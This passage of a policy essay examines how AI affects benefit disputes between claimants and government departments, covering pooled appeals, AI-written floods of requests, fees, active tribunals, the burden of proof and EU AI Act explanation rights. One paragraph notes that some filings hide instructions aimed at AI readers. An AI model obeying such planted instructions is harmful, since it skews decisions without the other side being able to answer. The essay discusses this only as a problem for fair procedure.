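The department's third power is to collect the debt while she disputes it. If it deducts £60 a month and her appeal takes nine months, she will have paid £540 before anyone independent looks at the debt. To get a pause, she has to ask the department, which is her opponent. During Robodebt, the Australian government took the whole tax refund of Deanna Amato, whose court case later established that the method was unlawful. The government returned the money before her case ended, and the court ordered it to pay interest, but a refund comes too late for someone who has already missed a rent payment. Someone who is losing money every month also has a strong reason to accept a poor settlement.

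Finally, the state can change the rules after it loses. In February 2013 the English Court of Appeal ruled in favour of two jobseekers, one of them Cait Reilly, a graduate whom the jobcentre had made to work unpaid in a discount shop. It held that the regulations behind the work schemes were invalid. Ministers faced refunding up to £130 million to people whose benefits they had cut for not taking part. Six weeks later Parliament passed an Act that made the penalties valid retrospectively.

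The High Court held in 2014 that this Act breached Article 6 for people who had already appealed against a penalty, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2016. The European Court of Human Rights had taken a similar view in *Stran Greek Refineries v. Greece* (1994), where Greece passed a law that decided an ongoing case against the state in the state's favour. These rulings protect only people who already have a case under way, so they didn't help anyone who hadn't appealed when the British Act passed.

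A legislature has to be able to change benefit rules, including after a court decision it dislikes. A department can't change them without Parliament's votes, so this power is more accountable than the others. But it is entirely one-sided, because no individual can answer a defeat in court by changing the law, however good her AI is.

### Pooling the cases

AI might let one-shotters act together as a repeat player. If 100,000 claimants use one advocate service, the service could find the same error in thousands of notices, choose the strongest case to take to a higher tribunal, and keep a record of every ruling. Galanter proposed organising weaker parties. His examples include tenants' unions, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, and campaign groups that sponsor lawsuits. He also described a weaker form of organisation, a clearing-house that lets people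 share information, which is close to what an AI service could offer.

Pooling can defeat the strategy of paying off the awkward cases. In the example of the 10,000 doubtful debts, a ruling costs the department £16 million on average. If n people find the flaw, cancelling their debts costs £4,000 × n. Paying them off is cheaper than risking a ruling only if

n < 4,000.

That is 40% of the debtors, which equals the department's chance of losing. In general, quiet settlements save money only while the share of people to be bought off is smaller than the chance of losing. An excellent AI used by one debtor therefore changes very little, but a fairly good one used by half of them could force the department to defend its method or drop it.

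Legal aid lawyers have done this without AI. Galanter quotes one from New York who said a welfare department could buy out a single case, but a thousand cases changed its practice even if the written law stayed the same. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, a later reply to research on his essay, concludes more cautiously that such reforms have arguably helped some one-shotters in some areas of law.

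A shared service would also have a reputation to protect. If a legal aid body used AI to argue 10,000 appeals a year without misquoting a judgment, tribunal members might come to trust its work the way American judges trust the government's lawyers. The service could also track enough results to notice when its model was weaker than the department's, which no single claimant can do.

Most of the obstacles are not technical. Popular chatbots treat each user's dispute separately, and many people would not want their circumstances in a shared database. A service could ask for consent and share only the method behind each debt. Loyalty is a harder problem, because the person with the best test case may have a good offer and want to accept it. A union can solve this by having members agree in advance to share costs and decisions, but they give up some control. Galanter noted that the inequality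 can reappear inside the group, with a worker facing her own union much as she once faced her employer.

Commercial pooling also encourages weak claims, because companies that take a share of each successful claim earn more by filing more. In the Netherlands, such firms helped owners challenge the property valuations that determine local taxes. The state responded with a reform that stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain requests.

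Pooling is still the best reply to Galanter because it removes much of the department's advantage in choosing which cases to fight. It does not limit the department's power to compel evidence or to collect payment before a hearing. The department may also see 4,000 well-drafted appeals against one method more as a workload problem than as a test of the method's legality.

### When AI fills the channel

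Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected cases of agentic flooding, in which AI-written requests strain a public service. They used AI models to search for candidates in twelve countries, from benefit offices to courts, and a human reviewer checked each case before including it. A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make it easier to use the service.
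- There was evidence that demand had changed in a way that fits this explanation.
- An official or another reputable source had attributed the change to AI.

Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified, in 11 jurisdictions. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of them and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both changes. In almost all cases, a person used AI to write text and then submitted it herself. There was no sign yet of AI systems navigating government websites and filing claims on their own, so the word "agentic" overstates the evidence. Most users seemed to be acting in good faith, though some Brazilians had used AI to fake medical certificates for disability benefit, and a few organised campaigns had sent large numbers of information requests or challenges to voters' registrations.

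The collection can't show that AI caused the surges or how common they are. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive cases and had yearly volumes for just 25 of them. Some of those volumes began rising before ChatGPT appeared. The collection includes a case only if someone publicly blamed AI, which probably excludes many real cases and may let in some where an overworked official blamed AI for a rise with another cause. Officials made the link in 69% of the cases. Their view is some evidence because they see the letters, but a department with a backlog also has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve its own decisions.

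Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits and social insurance, reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and attributed most of it to AI. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. People are challenging costly refusals more often because it has become easy, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that they are more likely to win. As with the American federal lawsuits, AI may be helping some people win, while weaker new cases hide this benefit in the overall win rate.

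AI has helped people write comments on British councils' draft local plans. The councils' claims that AI explains the volume of comments are hard to test, because a contested housing scheme could draw many comments without it.

### Fees, limits and the people they stop

Governments responded explicitly to AI in 56% of the 84 cases. In 21 cases (25%), they introduced their own AI tools, for instance to sort comments on British local plans or to detect faked Brazilian medical certificates. In 14 cases (17%), they made it harder to submit a request, through fees, identity checks, limits or other obstacles. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after what it described as a wave of AI-written ones. Japanese officials blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on their IP address.

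Schmitz and colleagues don't expect flooding to bring governments to a halt, because friction works and officials can add it quickly. They worry that governments will wait for a surge and then make the service harder to use, because hiring people or redesigning a procedure takes longer.

A fee may restore the old number of requests but change who can make them. Suppose writing an appeal used to take time and trouble worth £150 to a person, and AI reduces this to £10. If the government then adds a £140 fee, the total is £150 again, but most of it is now cash, which the poorest claimants may not have even if they have plenty of time.

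A fee also filters claims by size rather than by merit. Someone with a 90% chance of winning £150 expects to gain £135 on average, while someone with a 10% chance of winning £4,000 expects to gain £400. If people appeal only when they expect to gain more than it costs them, a fee between those two amounts deters the person with the stronger claim but not the one with the weaker claim.

From 2013, workers in Britain had to pay up to £1,200 to take a case through an employment tribunal, although some could apply for a reduction. The number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The fees were partly meant to discourage weak claims, but the share of claims that succeeded also fell. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down the fees because they prevented access to justice. Most of these employment claims were against private employers, but a benefit claimant has even less money to spare. Benefit appeals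 in Britain are free, and many countries forbid fees for welfare applications.

Other kinds of friction hurt different people. An identity check does little harm to someone with a passport and a smartphone, but it may stop a homeless person. Requiring everyone to attend in person penalises people who are ill or live far away. A limit on requests per person is probably the mildest measure for someone with one appeal, and it would stop a user who wants to send 300 pointless ones. But it could badly affect a charity that files for hundreds of clients, unless the limit applied to each client separately. Friction can therefore break up the pooling of cases that gives individuals some of a repeat player's strength.

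Officials' concerns deserve to be taken seriously because the people who wait are often claimants too. Suppose an ombudsman receives 1,000 ordinary complaints a month and has just enough staff to handle them. If AI makes 100 of them take five times as long, the work equals 1,400 ordinary complaints, and the backlog grows by the equivalent of 400 a month. Someone with a one-page complaint about a missed care visit then waits longer because someone else sent 60 pages about a parking fine. False material is worse, since an official may spend hours looking for a document or judgment that never existed.

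A page limit seems the fairest first response to long submissions. It costs nothing, and an AI can shorten a complaint as easily as lengthen it. It would need exceptions for evidence, because a claimant may need 200 pages of bank statements to prove her earnings. Limits and fees on information requests are harder to justify when the department hasn't explained how it calculated a debt. If 1,000 people ask about the same kind of debt, the department caused many of those requests by not explaining its calculation.

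### AI reading AI

If people write with AI and officials read with AI, each side could end up producing text that no human wants. At the prices in the shopkeeper's case, a model can read a 4,000-page submission for $12, but a judge who spent two minutes on each page would need 133 hours. The main burden is therefore the human attention that a fair decision still requires. Other people have to wait if the judge reads everything, but she may never see the claimant's best point if she reads only a summary.

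A lasting stalemate seems unlikely, because only the state can end it. An overwhelmed office can set a page limit, charge a fee or close its online form. German and Japanese authorities have already dismissed some consultation responses in batches. That may be reasonable for a thousand copies of one campaign letter, but it would be indefensible for a thousand appeals against separate debts, even if the same AI wrote them all in the same words.

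AI readers also give people a new way to cheat. Some filings have contained hidden instructions aimed at the AI that would read them. An instruction that works influences the decision without giving the other side anything to answer, which itself breaches equality of arms. Officials then have good reason to screen every submission, so honest people also face delays and false alarms. A claimant who copies a template from the internet might submit a hidden instruction without knowing it, and she would then have to convince a suspicious panel that she hadn't put it there.

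## Protections that do not depend on equal AI

No AI can give the claimant the department's power to demand records or deduct money from her payments. But Parliament and the courts can limit how the department uses those powers, and can make her appeal depend less on how well each side argues. Many rules that do this are older than computers, and they would help her even if her AI were much worse than the department's.

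### A tribunal that investigates

A benefit tribunal can ask its own questions, order the department to produce a record, or rely on a legal point that neither side has raised. In *Inquisitorial interventions*, the tribunal judge Bano (2011) saw "no clear consensus" on how far British tribunals have a duty to do these things. In a second article of the same title, Bano (2012) argued that a power to investigate often implies a duty to use it, and that a tribunal may need to investigate at every step, starting with working out what the dispute is about.

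Suppose the claimant's employer reported her October wages twice. The department's submission gives only yearly totals, and her AI doesn't spot the mistake. A panel that only weighs the two arguments will probably uphold the debt, but one that asks for the wages month by month will see October twice. Asking takes a few minutes of the hearing, or delays the case by some weeks if the figures aren't in the file.

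In the contest formula, an active tribunal lowers r, which measures how far advocacy sways the decision. The table shows the effect on a strong case (m = 0.9) and a weak one (m = 0.1).

| Her case and her advocacy | r = 1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case, state four times better | 69% | 86% | 90% |
| Strong case, she is four times better | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| Weak case, state four times better | 3% | 7% | 10% |
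| Weak case, she is four times better | 31% | 14% | 10% |

When the department is better equipped, lowering r from 1 to 0.25 raises a strong case's chance of success by 17 percentage points and a weak case's by about 5. When the claimant has the better AI, the same change lowers a weak case's chance by 17 points and a strong case's by about 5. The change therefore mostly helps people who ought to win and hurts those who rely on a good advocate to win a weak case. A tribunal that finds new evidence can do even more, because discovering the duplicated wages raises m.

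The best-known British evidence comes from a 1989 government-commissioned report by Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn. They studied four kinds of tribunal (social security, employment, immigration and mental health) and used regression to separate the effect of representation from other influences, as Mullen (1990) explains in *Representation at Tribunals*. They found that specialist representation made success more likely. In mental health tribunals, it raised a patient's chance of success from 20% to 35%, according to a minister's answer in Hansard, Parliament's official record (*HL Deb 22 February 1993 vol 543 c7WA*, 1993).

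Similar results come from simpler comparisons in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 October 1987 vol 120 c884W* (1987), Citizens Advice's *Supporting justice* and JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*.

| Appeals | Success rate used for comparison | Success with a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, 1986 | 32% (claimant attended alone) | 47.8% |
| Support for destitute asylum seekers, 2008–09 | 39% (no legal representative) | 61–71% |
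| Benefits, 2012–13 | 47% (all appellants) | 63% |

Represented people did better in these tribunals, which suggests that advocacy still mattered, but representatives may choose stronger cases. Only the Genns' study tried to adjust for that. Mullen called their conclusion "virtually unassailable", which seems too confident, because a regression can control only for what the researchers recorded. In the Boston lottery, an offer of a lawyer added little when judges asked the questions, which is better evidence that active judging can work. Together, the studies suggest that active judging lowers r but seldom brings it close to zero.

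The Lord Chancellor accepted the Genns' methods but saw no significant evidence that tribunals were deciding cases inaccurately. The Genns' figures and his view could both be right, since some representatives may have won cases their clients should have lost. But a tribunal whose decisions depend on the advocate isn't doing all the investigating itself.

Much of a representative's value may come from gathering evidence. In a survey described by JUSTICE, supporting evidence from a health or social care professional was rated most helpful to appellants. Having an adviser scored 67% and having a lawyer 17%. A tribunal can ask for much of this evidence itself if someone reads the file early. Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* reports that panels in Northern Ireland adjourned 35.7% of benefit appeals in 2025–26. The rate was 30.8% for disability benefit appeals,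 where a legal member reads the papers in advance and can request missing evidence.

### Can a helpful judge stay neutral?

Slaw's *Active adjudication and impartiality* (2014) quotes the Canadian law dean Lorne Sossin, who argues that active tribunal members can reduce inequalities in representation, power and resources. The worry is that a judge who builds one side's case will want that side to win. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *One judiciary, but many pathways to justice* says the balance between helping a litigant take part and "stepping into the arena" is difficult and may differ between tribunals.

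The objection is strongest when a judge suggests arguments to one side, and weaker when she asks for facts, because she can't know whom the answer will help. A panel that asks the claimant about her income may find the October error, but it may also find the £150 a month she earns from cleaning.

AI creates a newer problem. If the panel relies on a summary from the same model that the department used, it may overlook the same exemption that the department missed, and it will be less independent than it seems. Whichever model it uses, the panel would be safer reading the original documents on any disputed point and showing both sides the summary so that they can correct it.

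### Proof first, collection later

Suppose nobody can find the wage records for one of the three years that the notice covers. Whichever side has the burden of proof, the claimant or the department, then loses on that year. In *Kerr*, the Northern Irish case in which Baroness Hale described benefit decisions as a shared investigation, she added that a remaining gap should generally count against whichever side had not done all it reasonably could to fill it. This is a good rule for contests between unequal AI systems, because fluent argument cannot replace the missing record.

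Putting the burden of proof on the state also lets some people keep money they owe. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 notices for £4,000 each, 700 are correct and 300 are wrong, and records are missing for a tenth of each group. If claimants bear the burden and can't find the records either, the department wrongly collects £120,000 from 30 people. If the department bears it, those 30 people pay nothing, but the department cannot collect £280,000 that 70 others owe.

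In pounds alone, the protection costs more than it saves. The best argument for it is that the department can obtain missing records and the claimants mostly can't. If the department uses its legal powers to get four-fifths of them from employers and banks, it loses only £56,000 of real debt and still collects nothing from the 30.

The burden of proof protects the claimant less if the department can take the money while she waits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because they might have nothing to live on in the meantime. The Court later refused to extend this to disability benefits in *Mathews*. A similar rule for the £4,000 notice would suspend deductions until the tribunal had decided. This would stop a mistake in the calculation from costing her the rent and put her under less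 pressure to accept a poor settlement, though it wouldn't correct the mistake.

At 4% interest, waiting nine months for £4,000 costs the department £120. People who appeal only to delay repayment could cost it more, since appealing is easy when a chatbot writes the appeal. A judge could deal with this by lifting the suspension when an appeal is plainly hopeless. But the department should have to show its calculation first, because an appeal against an unexplained figure can easily look hopeless.

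### The right to an explanation

A useful notice would list the wages used for each month and the source of each figure. The claimant might then see that the department had matched another woman's job to her record, an error she can recognise better than any AI.

The European Union's AI Act includes a right of this kind. It doesn't apply in Britain, so suppose she lives in Ireland. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the body using the system must provide this explanation. The developer is supposed to give that body the information it needs.

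It is doubtful whether she can use Article 86 today, although on paper the right already applies. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the exceptions in the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, don't include it.

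However, the postponed sections contain the rule that defines a high-risk system and the developer's duty to supply information. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before those sections start only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these provisions exclude every benefits system now in use from Article 86 for the time being. A court might read them more generously, since postponing the right along with the technical duties was not the amendment's stated aim, but a claimant shouldn't count on that.

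| Rule | When it helps her against a benefits department in the EU |
|---|---|
| A chatbot must tell people that it is an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but doubtful for existing systems |
| Notice that high-risk AI was used in a decision about her | From 2 December 2027, and by 2 August 2030 for existing public systems |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | The same dates |
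| Data-protection limits on automated decisions | Since 2018 |

The chatbot rule applies whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes. It is little help to a claimant when a model ranks claims in the background, because she never interacts with the model. The amendment delayed the duty to tell her about such a model, among others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

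Data-protection law is more useful for now, and the amendment leaves it largely unchanged. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2025 the CJEU applied this right to a customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but that showing how different personal data would have changed the result could be. For the claimant, that could mean learning what she would owe if October's wages were counted only once.

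This ruling partly answers the objection that people can't use explanations. Her AI, even a fairly weak one, can also translate a technical answer. But an explanation may describe the system in general without revealing what went wrong in her case, and she can know that an AI flagged her claim without knowing whether the £4,000 is right.

These rights are weaker still in criminal investigations. *The AI Act as a Safeguard for Equality of Arms* (2025) examines tools for analysing large collections of police data, as was done after the EncroChat hack. It argues that the Act will leave most of the fair-trial problems unsolved because its scope is limited and the rights it gives individuals have shortcomings.

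Explanations also take time. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo argues that each American demand for reasons and records made sense by itself, but that together they made government slow and hard to follow. Changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. He proposes a reusable file for each AI system, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and he wants courts to defer to agencies that audit their systems properly.

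That would be much cheaper than writing a technical report for every claimant, and her AI could use the file to check whether a faulty version produced her notice. The proposed deference is riskier because even if an audit finds a system 98% accurate, 400 of every 20,000 notices the department sends are wrong, and each person who receives one needs a tribunal that looks at the individual debt.

### When human review becomes a formality

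The GDPR also restricts decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone. A government may authorise them by law, but the law must include safeguards. Britain loosened its version in 2025, so a department can usually automate such decisions if it tells people, lets them object and provides human review on request. Human review could catch an obvious mismatch, such as a notice for a month in which the claimant's file shows no job.

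A department can avoid the restriction by having an official approve each result. The CJEU partly closed this loophole in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A benefits official who confirms whatever the model recommends might fall under the same rule, but a claimant would struggle to prove that the official never really considered her case.

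British disability appeals show how much a human check can miss. Claimants win about seven in ten hearings, yet they normally have to ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal, so an official had already reviewed most of the refusals that tribunals overturned. The tribunal often hears the claimant in person and sees new evidence, which explains some of the difference, but evidently not all of it.

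A department could measure the quality of its reviews by putting known errors into a sample of files and counting how many its officials correct. It could also give some officials the file without the AI's recommendation. If they disagree with the AI much more often than officials who see the recommendation, the review is mostly a formality. These checks take staff time, but far less than reviewing every case twice.

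### Simpler rules and forms

The remaining approach is to reduce how much advocacy a case needs. A one-page notice could put the appeal deadline at the top and list the disputed months, each with a box to tick for "this is wrong". Claimants would be less likely to miss the deadline or leave a simple factual error uncorrected, and those with a poor AI, or none, could start an appeal.

Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* describes work on the same problem in Los Angeles. More than half of the tenants facing eviction there in 2023 never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't respond. Researchers are running a randomised trial of redesigned paper notices with text reminders and free online access to court documents. The trial should show whether clearer procedure gets more people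 to respond, though the tenants' opponents are landlords rather than the state.

Some Canadian tribunals employ navigators who guide people through the process. Canadian Lawyer's *Adjudicative tribunals can be fixed* says that training registry staff to do this is relatively affordable. It also points to automated guides, such as the Solution Explorer of British Columbia's online tribunal.

Simplifying the rules themselves is harder, because a simple rule can be crude. Robodebt produced false debts because it averaged people's income, which was much simpler than checking what they earned each fortnight. A simple rule protects people only if its errors favour them, or if they can easily ask for the exact calculation. The department could, for example, ignore differences of less than £10 a month. It would lose some money that people owe, but avoid disputes that cost more than they recover.

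### Someone still has to object

Most of these protections begin only when the claimant does something.

| Protection | Error in the £4,000 notice that it could catch | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Active tribunal | Wages that the employer reported twice | Appeal, and preferably attend |
| Burden of proof on the department | A debt with no records behind it | Dispute it |
| No collection before a hearing | No error in the sum, but deductions for a debt she may not owe | Appeal |
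| Explanation | Another person's wages in her record | Read it, and often ask for it |
| Human review | A debt that her own file contradicts | Often ask for it |
| Simpler notice | A missed deadline or an easily corrected month | Read it and reply |

A tribunal panel can't question someone who doesn't attend, however helpful it is. In 45% of the British benefit appeals heard in 1986, neither the claimant nor a representative attended. The figures in Hansard imply that about 9% of those appeals succeeded, compared with 32% when the claimant attended alone. In Northern Ireland in 2025–26, 58.2% of oral appeals succeeded, compared with 25.2% of those that panels decided on paper. People usually choose between the two, as the Nuffield Foundation's *Tribunal decision making* points out, so those with stronger cases may be more willing to attend.

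Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, criticise the American approach to AI because people's rights begin "only after the harm occurs". They would give people a constitutional right to refuse some systems. That is a drastic remedy for a benefits calculation, since someone still has to calculate the benefit. A more practical way to act earlier is to check every case automatically. The Stanford team is piloting a tool that helps court staff find legal errors in default judgments before the court enters them, without the tenant having to ask for the check. A benefits department could likewise be required to confirm, before sending any notice, that it holds a wage record for every month it is charging.

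Suppose again that 1,000 people receive notices for money they don't owe and that 300 of them appeal. A tribunal that decides every appeal correctly saves those 300. A check that catches only half of the errors before the notices go out saves 500 people, and at the same appeal rate the tribunal saves 150 of the other 500, for a total of 650. If an advocate AI also doubles the share of people who appeal, the tribunal saves 300 of the other 500, and the total rises to 800.

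The AI adds those 150 people without arguing better than the department's system, because it only has to tell them that the notice may be wrong, help them send the appeal before the deadline, and persuade them to attend the hearing. These protections can replace much of an advocate's skill in argument, but most of them still depend on somebody telling the claimant to use them.
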